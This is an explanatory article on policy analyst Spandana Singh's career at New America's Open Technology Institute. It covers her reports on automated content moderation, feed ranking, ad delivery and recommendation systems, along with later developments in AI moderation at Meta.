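# Spandana Singh: career and work on content moderation and algorithmic transparency at New America's Open Technology Institute

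## Who is Spandana Singh, and what is known of her career?

Spandana Singh, who also publishes as Spandi Singh, was a policy analyst at the Open Technology Institute (OTI), a technology policy programme of the Washington think tank New America. In 2019 and 2020 she wrote five reports on the software that shapes what people see online. The first four each cover one use of that software (removing posts, ordering search results and news feeds, placing advertisements, recommending videos and products) and mostly explain how particular companies do it. This makes them useful to readers who need to understand how the systems work before considering the policy arguments. Five organisations drew on the reports in the Coalition to Fight Digital Deception's *Trained for Deception* (2021), a paper on AI and disinformation that links repeatedly to *Special Delivery* (2020), Singh's report on advertising.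 OTI was one of the five, so this was partly self-citation, but Mozilla and the Anti-Defamation League also signed the paper.

OTI's stated aim is for every community to have equitable access to digital technology and its benefits. According to its fifteenth-anniversary *Impact Report*, it concentrated on internet access, affordability and adoption until 2014. By the time of Singh's reports, it was also heavily involved in debates about how platforms behave. Around 2019, according to New America's *Tech Governance* page, OTI criticised the charter of Facebook's content oversight board, supported letting users carry their data from one service to another, and joined a coalition against a federal proposal that would have given housing providers new defences in discrimination cases. OTI campaigns as well as doing research, and Singh's reports end with recommendations to companies and lawmakers.

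Content moderation is the making and enforcing of a platform's rules on what users may post. After writing a rule against, say, harassment, a company has to find the posts that break it, decide each case and act on the decision, for instance by deleting the post or suspending the account. People do some of this work, but on the largest platforms software does much of the finding and some of the deciding. It often uses machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a person. New America's *The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation*, a chapter of Singh's first report, notes that YouTube publishes the number of removed videos that its software flagged first, and the share of those videos that it took down before anyone had watched them.

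Algorithmic curation applies to content that stays up. An algorithm decides which items each user sees and in what order, as in search rankings and news feeds. Recommendation systems go further and suggest things the user did not ask for. In advertising, the advertiser chooses the kinds of people an ad should reach (ad targeting), and the platform then automatically selects who in that audience sees it (ad delivery). Singh (2020), in *Charting a Path Forward*, uses "algorithmic content shaping" as an umbrella term for all of these practices, including moderation.

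### Education and posts

Most public information about Singh's career comes from short biographies that employers, magazines and event organisers published alongside her work. These are good evidence of which posts she held, but few are dated, so it is hard to tell from them when she held each one.

Singh comes from India and studied at the University of California, Berkeley. According to New America, she earned a B.A. there in international development and media studies, which Cramer, Bridgers and colleagues (2018) describe as a double major in *The Millennials Initiative 2018*. The online magazine Fair Observer, in *Spandana Singh*, also lists technology entrepreneurship among her subjects. None of these sources gives her graduation year, though Cramer and colleagues call her a recent graduate in July 2018.

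Before joining New America, she worked at the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank arm that invests in private business in developing countries, and at UNICEF in Indonesia. These details come from *Spandana Singh*, her author page at the Middle East Institute (MEI), a Washington think tank that published two of her articles. Cramer and colleagues had already listed the World Bank Group and UNICEF, less specifically, in 2018. She also held a public policy fellowship at Twitter's headquarters in San Francisco, her only known post at the kind of company she later studied. The fellowship was probably the last of the three posts, since New America and MEI both place it directly before she joined New America, but neither dates it or describes her work there.

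She came to New America as one of ten Millennial Public Policy Fellows for 2017–18. The Citi Foundation supported the eleven-month fellowship, which placed each fellow in one of the think tank's programmes, in her case OTI. Cramer and colleagues list her subjects as content moderation, surveillance, efforts to counter violent extremism, and transparency reporting, in which companies regularly publish figures on removals, appeals and government requests. Her research paper, *Taking Down Terrorism*, examined ways to evaluate how platforms moderate and remove extremist content and accounts. So she was already working on how outsiders could judge moderation about a year before the series began.

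The same volume announced that she would move into a full-time role at OTI after the fellowship. A Fair Observer profile from about 2018 describes her as a policy program associate working on content regulation, corporate transparency, privacy, surveillance and emerging technologies. By February 2020 she was a policy analyst, the title she used in *Special Delivery*. MEI's list of her subjects in that role adds disinformation and intermediary liability, which is a platform's legal responsibility for what its users post. In March 2021 she appeared at the Mozilla Foundation's online festival, and Mozilla Festival's *Spandana Singh* (2021) describes her as leading OTI's projects on much the same topics.

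As an analyst, Singh did more than write long reports. According to the notes to *Charting a Path Forward*, OTI held roundtables on algorithmic accountability in June and July 2020 and posted recordings of public discussions, one on advertising algorithms and another on ranking and recommendation. In the same weeks, Singh wrote a blog post on the Digital Services Act, the European Union law on platforms then in preparation, and co-wrote a statement for a congressional hearing. Her two articles for MEI, from November 2020 and August 2021, covered content moderation in the Middle East, including the harm that flawed moderation can do to people who write in Arabic.

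New America now describes Singh's analyst post in the past tense. The latest dated biography that lists her in the post is Mozilla's, from March 2021. MEI's page also lists her in it, beside the August 2021 article, but the page's text could easily be older than the article. No first-hand source appears to give the date she left OTI or name a later employer.

### Affiliations

Singh also worked with other organizations during her time at OTI. In 2018 she was the cybersecurity and technology fellow at Young Professionals in Foreign Policy, a network for people early in foreign policy careers. The Toda Peace Institute's author page, *Spandana Singh*, places that fellowship in the network's Washington chapter. She was also a fellow and the vice president at the Internet Law and Policy Foundry, a similar organization for people starting out in technology law and policy. MEI lists her Foundry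 roles as current and New America lists them as past, which suggests that MEI's biography is older.

She was also a non-resident fellow at the Esya Centre, a policy research organisation in New Delhi. VentureBeat's guest author profile, *Spandana Singh, Open Technology Institute*, links that post to research and advocacy on government surveillance, data protection and platform accountability, and lists her as a member of the World Economic Forum's Expert Network. New America's page on her also lists her as a member of the fifth class of Google's Next Gen Policy Leaders. That page describes all three affiliations in the present tense, but it is weak evidence of what she does today because she no longer works at New America.

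Singh's participation in the Google programme is worth examining because her reports cover Google and its subsidiary YouTube. New America does not say when she took part. MEI's fairly detailed biography and the VentureBeat and Mozilla profiles do not mention the programme, so she may well have joined it after the series was finished.

### Collaborators

Her first credit in this field is an acknowledgment for research support in *#DIGITALDECEIT* (Ghosh and Scott, 2018), a study of how the ordinary tools of online advertising also serve political disinformation. Dipayan Ghosh was a New America fellow who had worked on privacy policy at Facebook, and Ben Scott was a senior adviser at the think tank. The study came out in January 2018, in the middle of her fellowship year. Two years later, she relied on it in *Special Delivery* for much of her account of how companies follow people around the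 web, from cookies to location data.

Singh and K.J. Bagchi wrote OTI's statement for the July 2020 hearing on the PACT Act, a bill that would have required platforms to report on their moderation and would have amended Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. They also co-wrote a report on how platforms were handling false information about COVID-19.

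Two people reviewed drafts of the series. In *Special Delivery*, Singh thanks Nathalie Maréchal of Ranking Digital Rights, a project that scores technology companies on how openly they treat users' rights, and Joe Westby, who researches technology and human rights at Amnesty International. In *Why Am I Seeing This?* (2020), her report on recommendation systems, she thanks only Maréchal. *Getting to the Source of Infodemics*, a 2020 report by Maréchal, MacKinnon and Dheere, lists Singh among ten reviewers, with the caveat that none of them necessarily agreed with it.

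Westby was an independent reviewer, at least institutionally. Maréchal's independence is less clear, because Ranking Digital Rights was then part of New America and the same foundation paid for her report and for Singh's. But her approach to the subject did differ from Singh's. Maréchal and her colleagues treat the targeted advertising business model as the root cause of platforms' failure to contain misinformation, while Singh expected that model to last for the time being and looked for ways to limit the damage.

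### The series and its funding

The series carries the title *Holding Platforms Accountable: Online Speech in the Age of Algorithms*. Its five reports are:

- *Everything in Moderation* (July 2019), on automated moderation, with case studies of Facebook, Reddit and Tumblr.
- *Rising Through the Ranks* (late 2019), which New America summarises as a study of how algorithms rank and curate search results and news feeds.
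- *Special Delivery* (18 February 2020), on ad targeting and delivery at Google, Facebook and LinkedIn.
- *Why Am I Seeing This?* (25 March 2020), on recommendation systems at YouTube, Amazon and Netflix.
- *Charting a Path Forward* (9 September 2020), which draws together the other four and adds recommendations.

The original plan was for four reports. Singh called *Special Delivery* the third of four and *Why Am I Seeing This?* the final one. The fifth followed OTI's discussions that summer and takes several of its points from them.

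Singh thanks Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the foundation of Craigslist's founder, for supporting the work in all three 2020 reports. New America also takes money from companies that the reports examine. *Special Delivery* has the fullest disclosure. Google, Facebook and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, all fund work at New America, and a co-founder of LinkedIn had a seat on New America's board, so every company in the report's case studies had some tie to its publisher. New America states that none of them contributed directly to the research or writing, and that funders do not direct or influence its research. *Why Am I Seeing This?* carries a similar notice about Google, which owns YouTube.

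Readers have to take the statement about influence largely on trust. The reports do criticize their donors. *Special Delivery* gives each of its three companies a section on the controversies around its advertising, and *Why Am I Seeing This?* faults YouTube for explaining so little about how its recommendations work. But this criticism does not show whether an author with other funders would have gone further, for example on the advertising business model.

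The disclosure matters most where *Charting a Path Forward* recommends that companies make it easy for users to move their data between services. Singh calls the Data Transfer Project, an industry scheme for doing so, a good starting point. Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter all contributed to the project. The first four also funded New America, which the report discloses in the same passage.

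## What did she conclude about automated content moderation?

In her first report, *Everything in Moderation* (July 2019), Singh concluded that automated moderation tools work well only where a rule is clear and examples of violations are plentiful. For everything else, she wanted companies to use the tools to help human moderators, not replace them. She based this view on a review of published work and her own case studies of Facebook, Reddit and Tumblr, and did not test the tools. The review relies heavily on *Mixed Messages?*, a paper by Duarte, Llansó and Loup for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. Eight of the eighteen notes in New America's online chapter on the tools' limits cite it.

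A review of this kind can show what sorts of mistakes the tools have made and why they are likely to recur, but it goes out of date quickly. It also can't establish how common the mistakes are, because companies published very little about error rates and the known examples are the ones somebody noticed and publicised.

The three platforms are at least varied. Facebook moderates centrally, while Reddit leaves much of the work to volunteers, who write rules, remove posts and configure automated tools (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, *In the Queue*, 2025). One such tool, AutoModerator, flags posts that match patterns the volunteers choose. According to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), it saves moderators time and spares them some distressing material, but people still have to correct its mistakes.

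Tumblr banned adult content in December 2018 and relied on software to find it. Users soon complained that the filter was flagging vases and mannequins, The Independent reported in *Tumblr ban on pornography ban flags vast number of posts across site*. Tumblr had warned that the software would make mistakes, and it let users appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, blamed the rule as well as the filter in *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did*, arguing that Tumblr already had rules against illegal content and didn't need a broader ban.

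### Four limits of the tools

Singh's first limit is accuracy, which depends on what a tool is looking for. Her examples of success are child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement, where developers have large collections of examples and a fairly clear definition. Much of this work is matching, which is easier than judging: the software computes a short code from a known image and looks for the same code among new uploads. Hate speech and extremism are much harder. People disagree about what the terms cover, and wording varies between regions and groups. (Copyright is a less clean success than Singh suggests, since software can recognise a song but can't easily tell whether a parody is using it lawfully.)

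Automated tools also have difficulty with context, because the same words or image can be acceptable in one post and forbidden in another. Singh gives the example of an image tool that can detect a bare breast but probably can't distinguish pornography from breastfeeding, which many platforms allow. Tools also go out of date. LGBTQ+ users noticed that Twitter searches for hashtags such as #gay and #bisexual turned up few results, which Twitter blamed on an outdated algorithm that had treated the hashtags as potentially offensive. White supremacists, meanwhile, had started using company names such as "Google" and "Yahoo" in place of ethnic slurs. Human moderators can sometimes check who is posting, but Singh warns that giving a tool this information could make it harsher on particular groups.

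Bias enters through the training data. Developers built most language tools for English, so the tools tend to make more mistakes in dialects and in other languages, especially those with little text online. People also label the training examples, and their opinions about what counts as hate speech end up in the tool. Developers can check whether the labellers agree, but Singh points out that this does little to correct a view that most of them share. For example, if nine out of ten labellers misread a dialect expression as a threat, agreement will be high even though the label is wrong.

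The last limit is that the tools are opaque. Companies told critics that the tools were trade secrets and that disclosing details would help people evade them. Even researchers often can't tell how a machine learning system reached a decision. Users often received removal notices that didn't explain which rule a post had broken, and some appeals processes didn't let them add context.

Accuracy, context and bias overlap a lot. A tool that misses context will be inaccurate, and probably most inaccurate for groups its training data leaves out. Opacity is different because much of it comes from companies' choices about what to disclose, so better models wouldn't remove it.

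### Why agreement with people is a weak measure

Most studies of language software define accuracy as how often the software agrees with a person. Singh considers this a poor standard for moderation because people have biases too. A tool that agreed with a prejudiced reviewer on every post would score 100%. She recommends also looking at false positives (harmless posts that the tool flags) and false negatives (violations that it misses), and considering how both affect people's expression.

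A made-up example shows how much a single accuracy figure can leave out. Suppose users publish 100 million posts a day and 0.1% of them break the rules. A tool catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts.

| Illustrative figures | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless posts | 999,000 | 98,901,000 | 99,900,000 |
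| All posts | 1,094,000 | 98,906,000 | 100,000,000 |

The tool classifies 99% of posts correctly, yet about 91% of the posts it flags are harmless. A tool that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would still leave about half of the flags wrong. Real platforms can set a tool to flag only the clearest cases, but then it misses more violations. When violations are rare, even a small error rate on harmless posts can cause a very large number of wrongful removals.

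### Keeping people in the loop

*Promoting Greater Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency Around Algorithmic Decision-Making in Content Moderation* (2019), OTI's announcement of the report, recommends that automated tools "supplement, not supplant" people. In the example above, reviewers who checked each flagged post before the platform removed it could save most of the 999,000 harmless posts. This would be expensive, because if each reviewer made 500 decisions a day, the platform would need almost 2,200 of them on duty every day.

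Human reviewers also make mistakes, and the job can harm them. Aspen and Singh (2020), in *The flaws in the content moderation system*, describe low-wage contractors doing difficult and often traumatising work, and complain that platforms reveal little about how they train reviewers or which languages those reviewers can handle. The case for human review is therefore weaker than it first looks, unless the company employs people who know the language and gives them enough time to decide.

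Singh made a similar point in *What would it take to moderate a platform as big as Facebook?* (Wood, 2020), a radio interview for the business programme Marketplace. Wood interviewed her two days after Facebook released an independent audit of its civil rights record. The auditors had found that Facebook enforced its rules unevenly and left harmful content up for too long. Singh was wary of spending more on moderation software because the public had no good data on whether it worked. She also doubted that money alone would fix human moderation, and wanted to know what companies were spending it on, including training and moderators' mental health.

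In the same interview, she argued against a single "gold standard" of moderation for all platforms. She thought different approaches were good for free expression, as long as each company was open about how it trained its moderators, how accurate they were and how they affected users' speech. This fits her criticism of the tools, because mistakes would be much harder to escape if a few companies' standards and software decided what everyone could post.

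Her comments on misinformation are harder to reconcile with her caution. By July 2020, Facebook and other platforms had acted quickly against false claims about COVID-19, the subject of her report with Bagchi. Singh saw this as evidence that they could do more, and asked why they had been slower to act on election and voter suppression disinformation. She suggested that companies might avoid subjects they saw as more political. But platforms had also lost many of their human moderators early in the pandemic and turned to automation, which EFF considers a significant factor in a decline in transparency, free expression and users' access to remedies. The COVID-19 response shows that platforms could act faster, but not that they could do so accurately.

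### The Middle East articles

Singh applied her analysis most concretely in two articles she wrote with Eliza Aspen for the Middle East Institute. The clearest case, in the November 2020 article, is YouTube's removal of videos documenting atrocities in Syria. Machine learning software that Google had introduced to detect extremist content mistook evidence of violence for propaganda. The affected groups included Airwars, which monitors conflicts, the investigators at Bellingcat, and the Syrian Archive, which verifies and stores records of human rights violations. This illustrates the context problem, since the footage may look much the same whether a militant group or a human rights group posts it.

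Aspen and Singh also criticised a figure in Facebook's enforcement report, where the company said its software had detected 94.5% of hate speech before a user reported it. Facebook gave no success rates for individual languages, so the average could hide much worse results in some of them. For example, if 1% of the hate speech were in a language where the software found only 40% of it first, a rate just above 95% in all other languages would still give an average of 94.5%. Facebook also calculated the figure only from hate speech it acted on, so it leaves out posts that neither the software nor any user caught.

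Facebook attributed its weakness in less common languages to a lack of training data. Aspen and Singh responded by citing Burmese. After the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, Facebook hired 100 Burmese-speaking moderators, who built a dataset by hand that the company used to train a hate speech classifier. This is fairly strong evidence that data was scarce partly because Facebook hadn't invested enough in creating it, although the article includes no figures on how well the classifier worked.

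Arabic has many speakers, but its standard written form, which developers mostly use to train language software, differs considerably from the dialects people use in conversation and often online. For *Content moderation trends in the MENA region* (2021), Aspen and Singh interviewed activists, journalists and others from the region. A Libyan academic told them that Twitter had removed a message to another Libyan writer that contained a colloquial word for "idiot". Another interviewee described a Saudi dialect speaker whose post about a football match was removed, probably because the local word for a goal roughly translates to "missile".

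A Palestinian journalist told the authors that Palestinians commonly expected Facebook to take down posts with the Arabic words for "protest" or "occupation", and had learned to disguise those words. A Syrian journalist who had repeatedly lost his account described the opposite problem. He said that he had reported graphic images posted by pro-government journalists, and that Facebook had left them up.

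The interviews show what can go wrong, but they are weak evidence about software in particular. Almost all the interviewees were anonymous, and Twitter didn't explain why it removed the "idiot" post, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a program or a person had made the decision. The authors themselves describe most of the evidence in the area as anecdotal, partly because companies didn't break their figures down by country or language, and they fault human moderators as well as automated tools.

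### Automated moderation in 2025 and 2026

Singh's 2019 claim that tools are unable to comprehend nuance is now too strong because of large language models. Older classifiers mostly scored a post by its resemblance to labelled examples. A language model can assess a post against a written rule, taking into account the conversation around it, and can often handle slang or a language for which the company has few labelled posts. Current models that accept images can usually distinguish breastfeeding from pornography.

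Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has publicly gone furthest towards automated moderation. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its content rules over the next few years, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) covered its plan to rely less on outside contractors. In June, the Financial Times reported a much faster timetable. According to Social Media Today's (2026) summary of that report, AI was already handling 50% of content review and Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* describes the target more narrowly, as more than 90% for some types of content.

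People keep a role in this system, but not the one Singh wanted. Meta explains in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that expert teams set the policies, train the models, check their performance and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Singh and Aspen wanted a human reviewer to help moderate the content itself, especially where the language or context was difficult. If Meta carries out its plan, software will decide most ordinary cases without a human reviewer.

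It is less clear whether this makes moderation worse. The Decoder reports Meta's figures of 13% fewer errors and 10% more violations found, along with an insider's complaint that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and had too little oversight for such a fast rollout. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* says Meta's training material included human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Agreement is again a problematic measure, since a model that learns from reviewers can learn their mistakes. Meta had also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and error rates for one model don't necessarily hold for another.

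In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, credits the new models with reaching more content, sparing reviewers some of the worst of it and improving moderation in languages with little training data. It also warns that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. So the problem with context has eased a good deal but remains, and people who want to evade a filter will presumably keep looking for gaps in it.

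EFF is more critical. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, cite documents leaked by the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, according to which the company's terrorism detection algorithms wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, not that the software deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. The figure predates the current models, so it is better evidence for Singh's account of the older tools than against the new ones. They also cite a more currently relevant finding from a 2025 Center for Democracy and Technology report, that labelled datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contain errors and bias, in part because companies hire too few annotators who speak the languages. EFF's first recommendation is that automation should help human moderators and not replace them, as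 Singh had recommended seven years earlier.

Reducing automation also has drawbacks, which Singh's 2019 report discusses less than wrongful removals. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026) summarises research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers on Facebook tripled after Meta reduced automated moderation in early 2025. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a more heated political climate, but a rise that large is hard to dismiss. Abusive content also still gets through in languages other than English. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* describes a 2024 test in which Meta approved 14 of 22 ads containing anti-Muslim abuse, submitted in English and four Indian languages.

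Even with better models, companies still have to decide how much to spend on the people who check them. Blackwell (2025) held design workshops with 33 moderation practitioners from industry and civil society for *Content Moderation Futures*, and traced companies' failures partly to exploitative labour practices, underinvestment in safety and the pressure of operating worldwide. Opacity has eased the least of the four limits. EFF finds that companies are relying more on automation but have yet to adopt many of the transparency and appeal safeguards that campaigners asked for. Meta's 13% improvement is hard to interpret without the original error rate. Like Facebook's 94.5% in 2020, it is also an overall figure that could hide much worse results in an Arabic dialect.

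## How did she explain ranking, advertising and recommendation algorithms?

After *Everything in Moderation*, Singh wrote three reports on what platforms show people rather than what they remove. The ranking, advertising and recommendation systems she describes mostly work by predicting how a person will react to each item and favouring the items whose predicted reactions are worth most to the platform. As in her first report, Singh drew on papers by company engineers, journalism and other researchers' experiments rather than testing the systems herself, so some of her claims are much better supported than others. Her figures describe the platforms in 2019 and early 2020, or earlier.

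### Search results and news feeds

*Rising Through the Ranks* probably came out in autumn 2019. Singh introduced the report in a post titled *Shining a Light on the Algorithms Behind Search Results and News Feeds*, which New America lists close to an item on the final charter of Facebook's oversight board. Facebook published that charter in September 2019.

A typical news feed algorithm starts with the posts it could show a user and estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on or hide each one. It then combines the estimates into a score:

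score = (weight for likes × chance of a like) + (weight for comments × chance of a comment) + … + (weight for hiding × chance of hiding)

The company chooses the weights, and the weight for hiding a post is negative. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 5%. If likes and comments count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A comes first. If a comment counts five times as much as a like, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.29, so B comes first, even though the posts and the user's tastes haven't changed.

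The choice of weights is therefore largely a business decision. According to ISD's *Understanding How Algorithmic Ranking Practices Affect Online Discourses and Assessing Proposed Alternatives* (2022), the "most interesting" content is usually whatever has the highest predicted value to the company, for example because it keeps people on the platform longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* points out that platforms have almost complete control over what they recommend but less over search results, because the search term limits what they can sensibly return.

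Position in a feed matters because people pay less attention to items further down. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's r/popular feed, used more than 1.5 million snapshots and found a sharp drop in activity on posts below rank 80. Posts at the top also had a higher share of undesired comments. Cause and effect are hard to separate because a feed of popular posts naturally puts active posts near the top.

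The evidence that ranking traps people in echo chambers is weaker. In *Why Am I Seeing This?*, Singh describes a concern that algorithms could show users only certain viewpoints or only popular and trending topics. The first would mean that people see different things, and the second that they see the same things. *More of the Same*, an audit of Google, Google News, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter with 1,598 US participants, supports only the second. The top results for newsworthy topics were strongly similar across participants with different politics, locations and backgrounds. This is good evidence against filter bubbles in news searches, but weaker evidence about feeds, where users don't type in a topic.

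Feeds can still influence opinion without isolating people from other views. In a 2026 *Nature* experiment summarised by Human Rights Research, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. The algorithmic feed increased engagement, showed more posts from conservative activists and made traditional news sources less visible. It also shifted users' views on policy and current affairs in a conservative direction, but had no major effect on partisanship or polarisation. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than an audit, though only for X as it worked during the experiment. Other platforms' feeds can differ greatly. In 2019, for example, YouTube was changing its algorithm to give established news sources more prominence.

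### How advertisers find people

In *Special Delivery*, her report on Google, Facebook and LinkedIn, Singh begins with the data behind targeted advertising and, following Ghosh and Scott, divides tracking into four kinds:

- **Web tracking** mostly uses cookies, small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. A first-party cookie follows the visitor around one site. A third-party cookie lets an outside company follow the visitor across every site that carries its code.
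- **Location tracking** uses GPS, mobile networks, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth to work out where a phone goes, and so where its owner lives, works and shops.
- **Cross-device tracking** links a person's phone, laptop and other devices to a single identifier, partly so that advertisers don't keep paying to show the same person the same ad.
- **Browser fingerprinting** recognises a browser by its combination of settings, such as its version, language, time zone and plugins. In an EFF study, 84% of participants had a unique fingerprint.

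Users can delete cookies, but fingerprints are much harder to avoid. Some advertisers even used a browser's "Do Not Track" request to help identify it. Data brokers add other records, including shop purchases, and companies guess what is missing. For example, a broker could infer someone's ethnicity from their name and postcode.

Advertisers use this data for ad targeting. On Facebook, they could choose people by age, location or interests, upload a list of particular people, or ask for a "lookalike" audience similar to an existing list. Advertisers can also deliberately leave people out, which makes the harm at this stage fairly easy to understand. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that it could buy Facebook housing ads that excluded users by "ethnic affinity", and in 2017 it bought rental ads that excluded African Americans, Jews and Spanish speakers, among others.

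Ad delivery starts after the advertiser has made these choices. Whenever a platform has space for an ad, it runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user, and the highest bid doesn't necessarily win. Google multiplied an advertiser's maximum bid by a quality score, which reflected how likely people were to click and how relevant the ad and its landing page were. An advertiser who bid $2 with a score of 8 would beat a rival who bid $3 with a score of 5, by 16 to 15. Facebook's formula was:

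total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + user value

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. User value is the ad's predicted quality.

This formula can exclude people whom the advertiser wanted to reach. Suppose an employer bids $2 per click for a job ad, and Facebook predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. If we ignore user value, the ad is worth 6 cents in an auction to reach a man and 4 cents in an auction to reach a woman. If the best competing ad is always worth 5 cents, the job ad wins every auction for men and none for women. Real competitors' bids vary, so the split would be less extreme, but a small difference in predictions can still produce a large difference in who sees the ad.

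Singh's evidence on Google comes from two earlier experiments. In a 2013 study, searches for names more commonly given to Black children brought up ads suggesting an arrest record 81% to 86% of the time, while ads beside names mostly given to white children typically didn't mention arrest. For a 2015 study, researchers simulated 17,370 job seekers and recorded 600,000 ads. Google showed ads for coaching towards high-paying jobs less often to the simulated women. Singh blames Google's delivery system for both results. That is plausible, but outsiders couldn't easily rule out the advertisers' choices or competition from other advertisers.

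LinkedIn, by contrast, depended much less on advertising. Before Microsoft bought it in 2016, about 18% of its revenue came from advertising and marketing, and 65% came from services for recruiters. Its data collection grew after the sale. In 2019 it bought Drawbridge, a company that used machine learning to recognise people across devices, when browsers were making cookies less useful.

### The Facebook delivery experiment

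The evidence on Facebook comes from a stronger experiment. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads to test whether delivery alone could skew an audience. They ran the ads in each comparison at the same time and with the same targeting. One test varied the budget, and the others varied only the content. Ads that differed only in content faced the same competition, so differences between their audiences had to come largely from how Facebook treated the content.

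Facebook reported the sex of the people an ad reached but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to build an audience of about 900,000 white voters from one set of media markets and 890,000 Black voters from another. They could then estimate from Facebook's location figures how many people of each race had seen an ad. They couldn't classify the roughly 10% of delivery that fell outside the chosen markets.

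In the budget test, the researchers set daily limits from $1 to $50. The campaigns with the lowest budgets reached audiences that were over 55% male, and those with the highest budgets reached audiences that were under 45% male. This supports an earlier hypothesis that women cost more to reach because other advertisers compete harder for them. An employer with a small budget could therefore reach proportionally fewer women even if Facebook made no judgement about the job.

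An ad's content had a larger effect. Without text or pictures, the audience was 48% men for an ad linking to a bodybuilding site and 40% men for a cosmetics ad linking to a fashion magazine. With pictures, the bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% men and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% women. When the researchers swapped the pictures partway through a campaign, the proportions reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates hadn't changed significantly.

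To test whether Facebook's software analyzed the pictures in ads, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female images 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all US users, the "male" images still reached audiences that were about 60% male, compared with about 45% for the "female" ones. Because people couldn't have been reacting to the pictures, the test suggests that Facebook's software classified an ad and predicted its audience before anyone had responded to it. Singh instead attributes the skew to data about how users had engaged with ads so far.

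The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job for 24 hours, with five different pictures for each.

| Job ads, all with the same targeting | Sex of audience | Estimated race of audience |
|---|---|---|
| Lumber industry | over 90% male | over 70% white |
| Janitor | over 65% female | over 75% Black |

In the most extreme cases, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. The figures for sex are more reliable than those for race, because all the white voters in the job test came from one set of markets and all the Black voters from another. A regional difference in interest in taxi driving, for example, would look like a racial one.

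For housing, the researchers dealt with this problem by running each ad twice, with the races switched between regions. The estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale. Singh writes that ads for houses for sale reached an audience that was 75% white, which doesn't match the paper's final version. She may have used earlier results, because an introduction with a much wider range, including ads that reached over 85% white users, also circulated. The final figures still show a skew, because ads with identical targeting reached different audiences, but they don't show that Facebook sent ads for houses for sale mainly to white people.

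Ali and colleagues say they can't tell how Facebook delivered job or housing ads in general, and they don't treat every skew as wrong. Few people would object that the audience for a country music ad was 80% white while the audience for a hip-hop ad was 13% white. Jobs and housing are different because US law prohibits discrimination in advertising them. In March 2019, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers targeting such ads by age, sex or postcode, but this doesn't prevent skewed delivery. The change could even increase the skew, since a broader target audience leaves more of the selection to Facebook. Singh cites later research that found skewed audiences under the new rules too.

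### Recommendation systems

In *Why Am I Seeing This?*, Singh describes three basic designs of recommendation system. A content-based system suggests items similar to those a person already liked, so someone who plays a lot of alternative rock gets more of it. Collaborative filtering uses patterns in people's behaviour instead of the content of the items. If people who bought one book often bought another, the system suggests the second to buyers of the first. A knowledge-based system matches an item's attributes to a person's needs, as when a job site compares a vacancy with a CV. It doesn't need a record of past behaviour, so it works better for new users. Most companies combine the three.

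YouTube's recommendation system had to choose from an enormous collection of videos, and users were adding more than 500 hours of video every minute. Drawing on a 2016 paper by Google researchers, Singh explains that the system chose in two stages. The first, candidate generation, used collaborative filtering and the user's history to cut the collection to a couple of hundred videos. The second, ranking, scored them using much more information, including their length and whether the user tended to watch long videos. Scoring every video this thoroughly for every visit would have been impractical.

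YouTube's ranking score was roughly the watch time it expected each time it showed a video. Until March 2012, YouTube had favoured videos that people were likely to click on, which rewarded sensational titles. Suppose 10% of people click on a video with a misleading title and leave after one minute, while 4% click on a better one and stay for eight. The first gets more clicks but averages only 6 seconds of watch time per showing, compared with about 19 for the second. Views fell in the weeks after the change, while total watch time grew by 50% a year for three years.

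Critics inside and outside YouTube argued that watch time also rewarded offensive and fringe videos that held people's attention. YouTube said in 2016 that it was no longer optimising for watch time and would balance it with likes, shares and user surveys. In January 2019 it began recommending fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. It later reported that watch time for these videos had dropped by 50%, but no independent researcher had verified that figure.

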